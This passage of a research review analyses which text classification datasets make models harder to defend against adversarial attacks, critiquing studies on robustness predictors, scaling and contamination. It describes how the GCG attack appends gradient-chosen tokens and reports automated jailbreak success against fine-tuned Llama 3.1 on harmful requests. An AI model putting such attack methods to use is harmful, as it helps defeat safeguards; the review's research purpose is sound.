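| Ease of learning | error rate of a small network that reads single characters |
| Words | average, minimum and maximum length in tokens, number of distinct tokens |

Dang and colleagues then trained a classifier on the sample and attacked it on the 100 test texts from the same corpus. Three of their attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack) replace words, and the fourth, DeepWordBug, misspells them. They aimed to predict the average ASR of the four attacks. They did this mainly for BERT and RoBERTa, but also reported results for three other models released by 2020.

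A random forest predicted robustness better than linear regression or gradient boosting. It averages many decision trees, each of which sorts the training sets by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a set has more than 5,000 distinct tokens. Gradient boosting instead adds trees one by one to correct the remaining errors.

They tested these predictors in two ways. In the within-corpus test, they fitted each predictor to 80% of the samples and tested it on the rest, so the fitting and test data could include samples from the same corpus. In the held-out test, they fitted each predictor to samples from five corpora, used two more for validation and tested it on the remaining two. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and measured ASR, in percentage points.

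| Model | Random forest, within | Random forest, held out | Linear regression, within | Linear regression, held out | Gradient boosting, within | Gradient boosting, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| RoBERTa | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| ELECTRA | 4.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-2 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| BART | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 7.4 |

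The forest's errors are small compared with the differences it had to predict. The reported error measures imply that BERT's ASR varied between training sets with a standard deviation of about 18 points. On held-out corpora, a linear formula did about as well as the forest for BERT, RoBERTa and BART. Gradient boosting was nearly as accurate as the forest within corpora for BERT and RoBERTa but did much worse on held-out ones, so its accuracy within corpora did not depend on rules that carry over to new corpora.

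The method could save time. For one training set of 900 texts, computing the features and predicting the ASR took 153 seconds, compared with 4,808 seconds for training and attacking a model. But collecting the 500 samples for the predictor took 72 hours, so the method saves time only for someone who wants to screen many datasets.

The predictions also carried over between similar models. Dang and colleagues fitted a forest to results from three of four models (BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller "distilled" versions), and it predicted the fourth model's results with an average error of 4.5 to 7.5 points. Colombo and colleagues likewise found that attack success depended strongly on the dataset and little on whether the model was BERT or RoBERTa.

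### Distinct words and number of classes

Dang and colleagues tested how much the forest relied on each feature by shuffling that feature's values among the training sets and measuring how much the predictions worsened. The number of distinct tokens and two measures of class separation had the most influence. They also found that the forest predicted a lower ASR as the number of distinct tokens increased and a higher ASR as the number of classes increased.

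Dang and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary indicates diverse training texts, which help a model generalize. This would support the view that varied wording helps the defender, although in training experiments variety helped mainly when it covered the attacker's kinds of change. Vocabulary size is also an imperfect measure of variety because it could partly reflect text length. Every training set has 900 texts, so longer texts mean more words in total and usually more distinct words. At the average lengths given earlier, 900 AG News items contain about 39,000 words and 900 Yelp reviews about 121,000. Length alone might make a dataset harder to defend, though, since TextFooler succeeded more often on longer IMDB reviews.

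The number of classes may affect robustness for reasons unrelated to language. An attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so more classes give the attacker more ways to succeed. The training sets are also a fixed size, so having more classes leaves fewer examples of each. If the classes are equally common, there are 450 training examples per class with two classes, but only about 64 with fourteen.

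The number of classes also nearly identifies the corpus. Apart from samples of Banking77 and the emoji tweets, all training sets with four classes come from AG News, all with ten from Yahoo! Answers, and all with fourteen from DBpedia. So a forest that appears to have learned the effect of having fourteen classes may only have learned how vulnerable models are on DBpedia.

Dang and colleagues merged the 77 labels of Banking77 and the 22 labels of the emoji tweets into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes, with the number chosen at random for each sample. This varied the number of classes while the source of the texts stayed the same, so it could have separated the effects of the two, but they do not report the results for these corpora separately. They also merged labels by their position in the list, so a class could combine unrelated emojis, which may have made the task artificially hard to learn.

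Dang and colleagues also do not report clean accuracy, so one can't tell whether the training sets with a low ASR produced robust models or inaccurate ones.

### Does class separation help or hurt?

Contrary to intuition, the paper by Dang and colleagues seems to report that well-separated classes make a model less robust, but its statements on this conflict with each other.

One of their measures, Fisher's discriminant ratio, divides the variation between classes, $S_B$, by the variation within them, $S_W$:

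$$\text{FR} = \frac{S_B}{S_W}.$$

A high value means compact classes that lie far apart. Dang and colleagues write that a low value goes with greater robustness and, in a figure caption, that a dataset with more separated clusters produces a more vulnerable model. But they also write that having many classes makes a model less robust because the classes overlap more, which implies that separation improves robustness.

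The Calinski–Harabasz index seems to add another contradiction. For $N$ texts in $K$ classes, its standard form is

$$\text{CHI} = \frac{S_B}{S_W} \cdot \frac{N-K}{K-1}.$$

For a fixed number of texts and classes, the Calinski–Harabasz index rises and falls with Fisher's ratio. Yet Dang and colleagues associate robustness with a low Fisher's ratio and a high Calinski–Harabasz index. The formula for the index in their appendix may explain this mismatch, because it has $S_W/S_B$ in place of $S_B/S_W$. If they also computed the index that way, a high value means that the classes overlap. Both results would then associate class separation with vulnerability, in agreement with the caption.

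The number of classes may also explain much of the link between a high index and robustness. With 900 texts, the factor $(N-K)/(K-1)$ is 898 for two classes and 68 for fourteen, so it raises the index when there are few classes, whether or not the first fraction is inverted. Datasets with fewer classes were also found to tend to have a lower ASR.

The link between a low Fisher's ratio and robustness could be due to the type of task. Dang and colleagues measured distances with a general-purpose sentence encoder, which places texts with similar content close together. Praise for a kettle is probably closer to a complaint about a kettle than to praise for a novel, so positive and negative reviews overlap. News items about sport and business should be further apart. Among the nine corpora, those with two classes are mostly reviews and those with ten or more are mostly classified by topic, so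 low separation between classes, a small number of classes and sentiment labels tend to occur together.

Separated classes seem to have gone with higher vulnerability in these samples, but the data do not show that separation caused it. The data are also compatible with the intuitive argument, which concerns distances in the attacked model's own representation. Two classes can overlap in the general-purpose encoder and still lie far apart in a BERT model trained to distinguish them.

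### How much information do nine corpora contain?

Samples from one corpus resemble each other in most of the 13 features and probably also in ASR. Suppose there are $c$ corpora with $m$ samples each, and that the ASRs of two samples from the same corpus have a correlation of $r$. If each ASR has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over all the samples has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{cm}\left(1 + (m-1)r\right).$$

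An average of $n$ independent samples would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{cm}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

With nine corpora and, for illustration, 100 samples from each and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is $900 / (1 + 99 \times 0.9) \approx 10$. Dang and colleagues drew about 56 samples per corpus on average and did not report the correlation. With 56 samples per corpus, the effective number is still about 10 if the correlation is 0.9, and about 18 if it is 0.5. Drawing more samples from the same corpora hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $c/r$.

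With only ten independent datasets, a linear formula with 13 features can generally fit any set of ASR values perfectly, even if none of the features affects robustness. A single feature would need a correlation with ASR of at least 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.09 if there were 500 independent samples.

Comparing samples from the same corpus could provide additional evidence. If samples of AG News with more distinct tokens also had lower ASRs, the task and the type of text could not explain the difference. Dang and colleagues do not report such comparisons.

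The within-corpus test can't show that the features affect robustness. A predictor could identify the corpus from its features and return the average ASR for that corpus. This would explain a share of the variation in ASR equal to $r$, or 90% in the illustration. For BERT, the random forest explained 90.4%.

This shortcut is even more effective because every sample from a corpus was tested on the same texts, so a predictor that identifies the corpus also accounts for how hard those particular texts are to attack. If each sample had been tested on 100 new texts, chance alone would typically have shifted an ASR near 50% by about two to four points. The forest's average error for RoBERTa was 2.5 points, which is within that range.

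This design also leaves the role of the training data unclear. A corpus with long, wordy training texts has long, wordy test texts too, so the features may predict ASR because they describe the texts under attack. One way to separate the effect of the training data from that of the attacked texts would be to train on one corpus and attack texts from another with the same labels.

The held-out test is more demanding, but four of the nine corpora consist of customer reviews. In a random split, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the two test corpora contains reviews while the five fitting corpora include other reviews. A predictor fitted on five-star ratings from Amazon should be more accurate on five-star ratings from Yelp. The average error of 4.5 points on "unseen" corpora therefore probably underestimates the error on a new kind of text.

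There is no evidence on whether the prediction works for a new kind of task, because all nine corpora involve classifying a single text, and none involves inference or paraphrase. In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so a sentence encoder would probably not separate "entailment" from "contradiction" by subject matter. If the forest associates low separation with robustness, it might predict a low ASR for every such dataset. That would be roughly right for SciTail but badly wrong for SNLI, where TextFooler overturned almost every correct answer.

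These results also do not show which datasets are hard to defend. Dang and colleagues added attacked texts to the training sets, as in adversarial training, and the forest then predicted lower ASRs. But misspelled and substituted words can increase the number of distinct tokens, and the forest already predicts a lower ASR for datasets with more distinct tokens. Its prediction could therefore fall whether or not the defence works, and it does not show whether the defence recovers more on one dataset than on another.

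### Training data and harmful requests

Researchers have also looked for such correlations in chat models, where attacks instead aim to make the model comply with harmful requests. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) studied how further training affects a model's refusal of these requests. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on six question-and-answer datasets. Four were harmless, covering general instructions, electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two contained harmful answers. They then ran three automated attacks with 80 harmful requests and counted how often each copy complied.

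Over all three attacks, the original model complied in 45 of 240 attempts (18.8%). After training on harmless data, it complied in 48 to 52 attempts (20.0 to 21.7%), and after training on the two harmful datasets, the rate was 42.5% and 61.7%. The differences among the harmless datasets are tiny, at most four successes.

Pandey and colleagues correlated the attack success rates with features of the six datasets. Success rates tended to be higher when answers were longer (a correlation of 0.71), more toxic (0.70), and less varied in their wording (−0.71 for the share of distinct words in each answer). For the questions, however, the correlation with word variety was positive (0.61).

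These correlations are probably less significant than they look. The p-value for answer length is below 0.001, which is consistent with 18 data points, counting each of the six datasets once for each of the three attacks. As with the nine corpora, repeated measurements of one dataset should not be counted as new datasets. With six data points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.1.

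The two harmful datasets also account for most of the pattern. Their answers average 123 and 374 tokens, while those on engineering, law and general instructions average 46 to 65. Longer answers tend to have a smaller share of distinct words because they repeat more of them. Varied answers may therefore appear to help because they are shorter, and long answers may appear to hurt because of the harmful content in these two datasets.

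Pandey and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits a feature's estimated effect into a direct part and a part that works through changes in the model's internal representations. They found that varied answers reduced vulnerability through such changes, and suggest that lexical diversity may improve robustness. But this method gives causal estimates only if no other property of the data explains the pattern. That assumption can't be checked with six datasets in which length, toxicity and word variety change together.

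The attacks also differ from word substitution because they may use any wording that makes the model comply. The model's resistance comes mainly from earlier safety training, which further training can weaken. An earlier version of the paper, *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), tested the models on 400 harmful requests without any attack. The original model complied with 17% of them, and the models trained on harmful answers complied with 57% and 62%. Most of their extra vulnerability therefore does not depend on adversarial wording, and it does not indicate how a film-review classifier reacts to synonyms.

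## Do larger language models change which datasets are hard?

The predictor that Dang and colleagues built from training-data statistics carried over between BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions. But in most of the available experiments, the order of datasets from most to least vulnerable changes when the models are much larger or have a different design. If difficulty depended on the dataset alone, that order should stay the same, and the predictor should carry over to those models too.

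### Ten sizes of one model

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models that all learned from the same text. They repeated four of their six tasks with Qwen2.5, a newer family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Their main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens to the original text without changing it. It starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeping the best one it tries in each round. The result is usually gibberish, such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" at the end of a work email.

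| Task | What the model decides | Clean accuracy, smallest Pythia (%) | Clean accuracy, largest Pythia (%) | Rounds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | is a film review positive? | 86.1 | 95.5 | 10 |
| Spam | is an email spam? | 98.0 | 99.0 | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | are two passwords the same? | 99.5 | 99.5 | 10 |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer? | 87.6 | 96.0 | 2 |
| Helpful | in which of two chats is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9 | 60.9 | 2 |
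| Harmless | in which of two chats is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4 | 68.8 | 2 |

Howe and colleagues chose the number of rounds separately for each task to keep success rates away from 0 and 100%. A 60% success rate after two rounds means something different from 60% after ten, so readers can't rank the six tasks by success rate, but they can compare how each task's success rate changes with model size.

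On IMDB, the median attack success rate (ASR) fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On Spam, the ASR was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. With Qwen2.5, larger models seemed more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and there was no clear trend on Helpful. The gap between IMDB and Spam therefore depends on model size.

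Howe and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from extra computation. They fitted

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

where $\rho$ is the ASR and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, as a fraction of what it took to pretrain the model. While $\rho$ is small, it grows roughly as $\kappa^a$. If $a = 1$, doubling the computation doubles the ASR, and if $a = 0.5$, it raises the ASR by about 41%. For GCG on Pythia, $a$ generally fell with model size on both IMDB and Spam. But for BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix one token at a time, $a$ rose with size on Spam. Even the direction of the trend on a single dataset can depend on the attack.

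Howe and colleagues then trained these undefended models adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model and added 200 attacked texts to its training pool. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They kept their initial advantage in robustness over smaller models but did not increase it.

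The datasets differed when the attacker put the tokens somewhere other than at the end of the text. A model with half a billion parameters kept its protection on Spam but not on Harmless, which is a much harder task even without an attack. When the tokens came at the beginning, models of every size lost most of their protection.

### Comparing two words

PasswordMatch and WordLength are synthetic tasks generated from templates. In one PasswordMatch text, the system password is "spinodal" and the user types "distraught", so the correct answer is "DENIED". In one WordLength text, the first word, "initial", is longer than the second, "smooch", so the correct answer is "FIRST". The model is instructed to ignore everything after the second word. The attack only adds tokens there, so it cannot change the correct answer, and every successful attack is a real error by the model.

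These tasks are therefore a useful complement to inference and paraphrase datasets, where some recorded failures come from edits that change the correct label. Both require the model to compare two parts of the input. Models still failed on these tasks, so bad synonyms do not explain all errors on comparison tasks.

But tasks that both require comparing words can differ in how vulnerable they are. Howe and colleagues could use ten rounds of attack on PasswordMatch but cut the attack on WordLength to two, which suggests that ten would have succeeded almost every time. One possible reason is that a model's input is tokens, which don't directly show the number of letters, so its predictions are less certain about which word is longer than about whether two words are identical. Accuracy on unattacked examples is consistent with this explanation. When the attacker appended random tokens, extra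 attempts typically helped less against larger models on PasswordMatch but more against larger models on WordLength.

But the attacker never changes the two words, so the experiment tests only whether a model can ignore irrelevant text. High block sensitivity is supposed to make it hard for a model to accept "youngster" for "child" while still reacting to "boy", and the experiment does not test this.

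### Three families, two opposite orders

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran tests closer to the earlier benchmarks. They fine-tuned T5, OPT and Llama models on five familiar datasets and attacked them with word substitutions. The attack uses the model's gradients to find an influential word, collects similar words as candidates, and picks the one that moves the text's vector furthest in the direction that increases the model's error. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the largest model they tested in each family.

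| Dataset | T5, 11 billion | OPT, 13 billion | Llama, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 92.0 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 76.7 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 66.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| AG News (topic) | 15.3 | 18.1 | 17.7 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 11.1 | 20.2 | 26.6 |

The datasets rank in nearly the opposite order for Llama and T5, with a rank correlation of −0.9. Two of the T5 figures are doubtful. A second table in the paper gives 47.5% for IMDB and assigns the 66.0% to a different version of T5, and the accuracies reported for AG News imply an ASR of 8.1%. Neither correction would remove the contrast between Llama and T5.

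The reversal depends on model family, not size. The two topic datasets were the least vulnerable in all five sizes of T5, but the most vulnerable in both sizes of Llama and five of the six sizes of OPT. Size did affect the gap between datasets. From the smallest to the largest T5 model, the attack success rate fell from 59.5% to 11.1% on DBpedia, but only from 95.9% to 92.0% on MRPC.

Yang and colleagues conclude that OPT and Llama, which read a text from left to right and predict the next token, withstand synonym substitution better than T5, which has a separate component for reading the whole input, but the attack may just suit T5 better. On SST-2, it replaced about 20% of the words for the largest T5 model and 7 to 9% for the largest OPT and Llama models. Some of its substitutions are also poor. In a pair of MRPC sentences about roadworks, it replaced "culvert" with "drains" in one and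 "septic" in the other, so the two sentences arguably no longer meant the same thing.

Results for a later Llama model support this doubt. *SEP-Attack* (2026) created adversarial texts using other models and then tested them on Llama 3 8B, which it prompted without training it on the task. The ASR was 38.7% on AG News and 65.0% on Yelp reviews, compared with 18.8% and 12.2% for a rival method, HAWR. The same Llama model can therefore look more vulnerable on news or on reviews, depending on the attack.

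### GPT-4o on Ukrainian texts

In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. They attacked three smaller models on rating product and travel reviews from one to five stars, sorting news headlines into five topics, and detecting manipulative Telegram posts. They then gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 600 texts per dataset and attack that had fooled the smaller models. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on the original and altered versions.

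| Dataset | TextFooler: original | TextFooler: altered | BERT-Attack: original | BERT-Attack: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 44.0 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 21.0 |
| News headlines | 61.8 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 52.0 |
| Telegram posts | 80.0 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 64.2 |

The abstract gives the losses as 6.9 to 15.0 points, but this range excludes news headlines under TextFooler, where GPT-4o lost only 0.8. Under BERT-Attack, it lost the most on headlines, at 10.8 points. On average, the smaller models also lost the least on headlines under TextFooler and the most under BERT-Attack, so the attack mattered more than the model for this dataset.

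Nobody searched for substitutions that would fool GPT-4o itself, so a direct attack would probably have done more damage. However, not every lost point is an error. Mudryi and Ignatenko checked samples by hand and judged at most about half of the substitutions acceptable, though some of the bad ones are harmless for the task, such as changing praise for a fresh cookie to praise for fresh milk. GPT-4o also had little accuracy to lose, since it scored only 28.8% before the attack and guessing among the five possible scores would give 20%.

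### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have run the same word-substitution attack on several text classification datasets against the strongest models of late 2026. New attack papers still often report results by dataset for BERT, as *PivotAttack* (2026) and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) do for the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. Even on this old model, the results depend on the rules of the attack. On SNLI, *PivotAttack* overturned 25.8% of BERT's correct answers with at most 100 queries per text, while *RL-ATTACK* reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% with about 13 queries.

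Existing research on newer models covers ordinary rewording. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). A language model rewrote each text once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure, such as the passive instead of the active.

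Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores more than changing sentence structure did on all three datasets (MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA). On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and structural changes by 1.6. On SQuAD, the losses were 3.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. Larger models tended to lose more than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). Kostić and colleagues infer that the effect of size depends on the task.

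The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smallest models scored too close to the level of guessing to lose much accuracy. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 25.7%, about what guessing among four answers would give, and lost 0.9 points. When losses are measured as a share of the accuracy above guessing, the trend can reverse, with smaller models losing more. By this measure, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters lost 21% and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion lost 17%. Qwen3 lost 24% with 4 billion parameters and 16% with 235 billion.

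The rewriting also did more damage to some of the three datasets than to others. On SQuAD, the program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. On MMLU, it was supposed to preserve technical terms, but in one of the paper's examples it turned Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" into a "ladder of necessities". Such changes may account for part of the larger loss on MMLU.

Accuracy can also fall only slightly when many answers change. If rewording turns a share $d$ of all answers from right to wrong and a share $u$ from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only $d - u$, whereas the ASR is $d$ divided by clean accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 80%, $d = 12\%$ and $u = 8\%$, accuracy falls by 4 points but the ASR is 15%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed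 by 0 to 5 points, but for 21.8% of the questions in one dataset, GPT-3.5's answer to the original wording differed from its answer to the majority of the paraphrases. GPT-4o's losses on Ukrainian texts are also net figures, so they probably understate how often its answers changed.

### Inference without nouns

In the most recent comparison of classification datasets, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied almost the opposite question. They removed words that a reader would need and checked whether models still gave the official answer. They tested eight large models and several older ones on GLUE tasks and on Adversarial NLI, the inference dataset that people wrote to fool models. The table shows the percentage of its above-chance performance that each model kept after all the nouns were removed.

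| Model | MNLI | RTE | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on inference data) | 72 | 19 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 40 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 30 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 40 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 29 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 48 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 17 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 34 | 38 |

Every model here held up best on MNLI, so that part of the order did not change with the model. The gap between MNLI and Adversarial NLI was small only for Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before it answers, and its figures rest on 400 texts per task. The two OLMo models, trained on the same data, hardly differ on MNLI despite their different sizes.

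A pair of sentences may no longer have a clear answer once its nouns are removed, so these are not adversarial examples. A model that keeps its answer may be relying on a shortcut. In MNLI, for instance, a "not" in the hypothesis often signals a contradiction, and removing the nouns leaves it in place. Stable predictions on MNLI in this test are therefore not evidence that the dataset would be easy to defend against synonym substitution.

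The results also depend on the scoring method. When nouns were removed from the MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance by plain accuracy, but 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its overall bias towards that answer. An attack that produces odd text could likewise push a model towards one label, and the ASR would then depend on how common that label is in the dataset.

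### Test sets that models may have seen

SST-2, IMDB and MNLI have been on the internet for years, so large models may have been trained on their test texts. This could distort comparisons between datasets in either direction. Suppose a model can work out 80% of a dataset's answers, and an attack reduces this to 60%, for an ASR of 25%. If the model has also memorised the other 20% of answers, its clean accuracy is 100%. If the attack's word changes make it get all the memorised answers wrong, the ASR rises to 40% and the dataset looks more vulnerable than it would if the model had never seen it. If the model still gets them right, the ASR falls to 20% and the dataset looks more robust.

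*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) concludes that models do use test data they have seen, based on experiments in which researchers deliberately added benchmarks to the training text. It is harder to tell whether a given model has seen the test data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites earlier research in which methods for detecting contamination rarely agreed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) suggests that a loss of accuracy under rewording may reflect memorised wording. But Faghih and colleagues also found many questions that models got wrong in the original and right in a paraphrase, which memory of the original does not explain.

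Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested more directly whether memory explains robustness on inference datasets. They searched a public collection of training text closely related to OLMo 3's and found the premises of 21% of MNLI pairs, compared with about 72% in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Adversarial NLI still held up worse than MNLI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if exposure made a dataset robust. Within each dataset, pairs with a premise in the collection held up about as well as the others.

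They also wrote 316 new pairs that no model could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia text that had appeared since September 2026. Some pairs were in MNLI's style and others avoided its telltale words. When nouns were removed, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested kept more on the pairs without the telltale words. The shortcut, rather than memory, explains these results, although models with secret training data may still have memorized MNLI itself.

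There is less evidence for sentiment, where familiarity with the task may matter more than memory of particular texts. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples. The smallest lost 18 times as much accuracy on an unfamiliar safety task as on SST-2, where a model can ignore the examples and rely on what it has already learned about sentiment. Such familiarity did not help against word substitution when Yang and colleagues compared T5 with Flan-T5 on IMDB. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 that was also trained on more than a thousand tasks, including some similar to IMDB, and it was the more vulnerable in four of five sizes. They suspect that it had learned more precisely which words matter, and that this helped the attacker find the words to replace.

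## Which experiments could separate the explanations?

Researchers have to change the data, ideally one property at a time, to find out which property of a dataset makes it hard to defend. Changing the model can change how datasets rank by difficulty, but it can't show which property is responsible. Image researchers have changed data this way for years, but most of the corresponding experiments on text have only been proposed.

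### Why comparing benchmarks is not enough

SST-2 and AG News differ in task (sentiment versus topic), number of labels (two versus four), average length (under 20 words versus 43), training set size (about 67,000 texts versus 120,000) and vocabulary. MNLI differs from AG News in using pairs of texts as input and in having three labels and a larger training set, with about 393,000 pairs. Its labels are also less certain, since people often disagree about them.

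There are six candidate properties (task, length, vocabulary, number of labels, sample size and label noise) but only three datasets. A linear formula with almost any two of the properties can fit three results exactly, so up to 15 different pairs could explain them equally well. More datasets would help separate these explanations only if the properties vary independently.

Similar results across datasets would not separate the explanations either. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared four datasets with different subjects and styles and found that the choice of dataset had little effect on the average attack success rate. Subject and style may not matter, or their effects may have cancelled out.

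There are also more than six rival causes. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, covers factors including the number of samples, their dimensionality and density, the distance between classes and the reliability of labels.

### The same images with different pixels

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) started from a similar puzzle in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. Ordinary classifiers do almost equally well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but CIFAR-10 is much harder to defend. The datasets differ in subject and colour, and also in their pixel values, which are mostly black or white in MNIST and mostly in between in CIFAR-10.

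To test the effect of the pixels alone, they pushed those of CIFAR-10 towards the extremes. A pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2},$$

where $p = 2$ leaves the image as it was. At $p = 16$, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.91. People can still recognise the objects, so the labels stay the same. Ding and colleagues trained a new model on each version and attacked it on images altered in the same way.

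An ordinary model's clean accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original photographs to 92.9% at $p = 16$, while an adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.4%. Blurring MNIST lowered accuracy under attack from 95.1% to 83.1% but left the ordinary model's clean accuracy at about 99%. A dataset can therefore become much easier or harder to defend while the task stays the same.

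The researchers also tested other possible causes. An attacker has less room to change pixels near 0 or 1, but letting the attacker go outside the valid range made almost no difference. The altered photographs also lie further apart, so the researchers rescaled versions of MNIST to have equal distances between classes. Accuracy under attack still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6% across these versions. They could not explain the rest of the effect.

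The method carries over to text better than the results do. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixels, each with a random brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker may shift each one by 0.1. If the label depends on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, the attacker can change a perfect classifier's answer on 20% of images. If the label depends on whether the average brightness is above 0.5, the attacker can do so on over 99%. Evidence spread over many pixels is fragile because the attacker can shift every pixel slightly, but a text attacker replaces a few words completely, so evidence spread over many words may protect a text.

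### The same texts with different labels

Online reviews often come with a star rating and a product category, so researchers could train classifiers for sentiment, star rating and product category on the same reviews, then attack each one. Text length and plainness of language would be identical, so neither could explain a difference in how hard the classifiers are to defend. If finer distinctions of meaning make defence harder, product category should be the easiest to defend and star rating the hardest.

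The experiment should use the same label counts for each kind of label. One way to do this is to drop three-star reviews and use two and four labels for both ratings and products. There is enough data for this. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) converted Yelp ratings to two labels, dropped reviews of more than 50 tokens and balanced the classes, and still had 407,298 training reviews.

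Nobody appears to have run the full comparison on text under attack. Dang and colleagues merged the labels of two datasets into different numbers of classes, but did not report those results separately. The closest precedent is again from images. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the usual ten labels or two merged ones, then scored both kinds on the two-label task, adding up the outputs of the ten-label models. The models trained with ten labels were more robust.

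One explanation is that a network trained on merged labels learns an average of the groups behind each label, and a smaller change to the input can disturb that average. Training on more labels may therefore help a model resist attack, even though testing on more labels gives an attacker more ways to succeed. Training a review classifier on star ratings and scoring it on positive versus negative would separate these effects in text.

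Experiments can also vary how similar the labels are while keeping their number fixed. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) compared sets of 50 similar bird species with sets of 50 dissimilar ones and found that attacks were easier on the similar species. Merging labels, by contrast, may have little effect over a wide range of label counts. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), merging 1,000 image classes into 232 lowered robustness slightly, merging them into 37 lowered it no further, and only the step to 17 made another noticeable difference. This study measured robustness to new kinds of images, not to attacks.

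When reviews are relabelled for another task, an edit can preserve one label but change another. In an example from *CAT-Gen* (2020), an attack on a sentiment classifier turns praise for a knife into praise for a phone case. This edit is a reasonable test of a sentiment classifier but not of a product-type classifier, so the attack should use only substitutes that preserve every label in the comparison.

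Relabelling also changes the number of wordings per label. Reviewers may name a kettle in two or three ways and praise it in hundreds. Researchers would have to measure this variety and choose product categories where it is similar. They should also check how often people agree on each kind of label, since star ratings are partly a matter of taste.

### The same texts in simpler language

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, carried out the rewriting step on a large scale. They point out that Wikipedia and children's books differ in topic and style as well as complexity, so they had Llama 3.1 8B simplify two billion tokens of educational web pages and trained small language models on either the originals or the simplified text. After further training on tasks that included MNLI, QQP and RTE, the two groups of models performed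 about equally well. These tests measured ordinary performance, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

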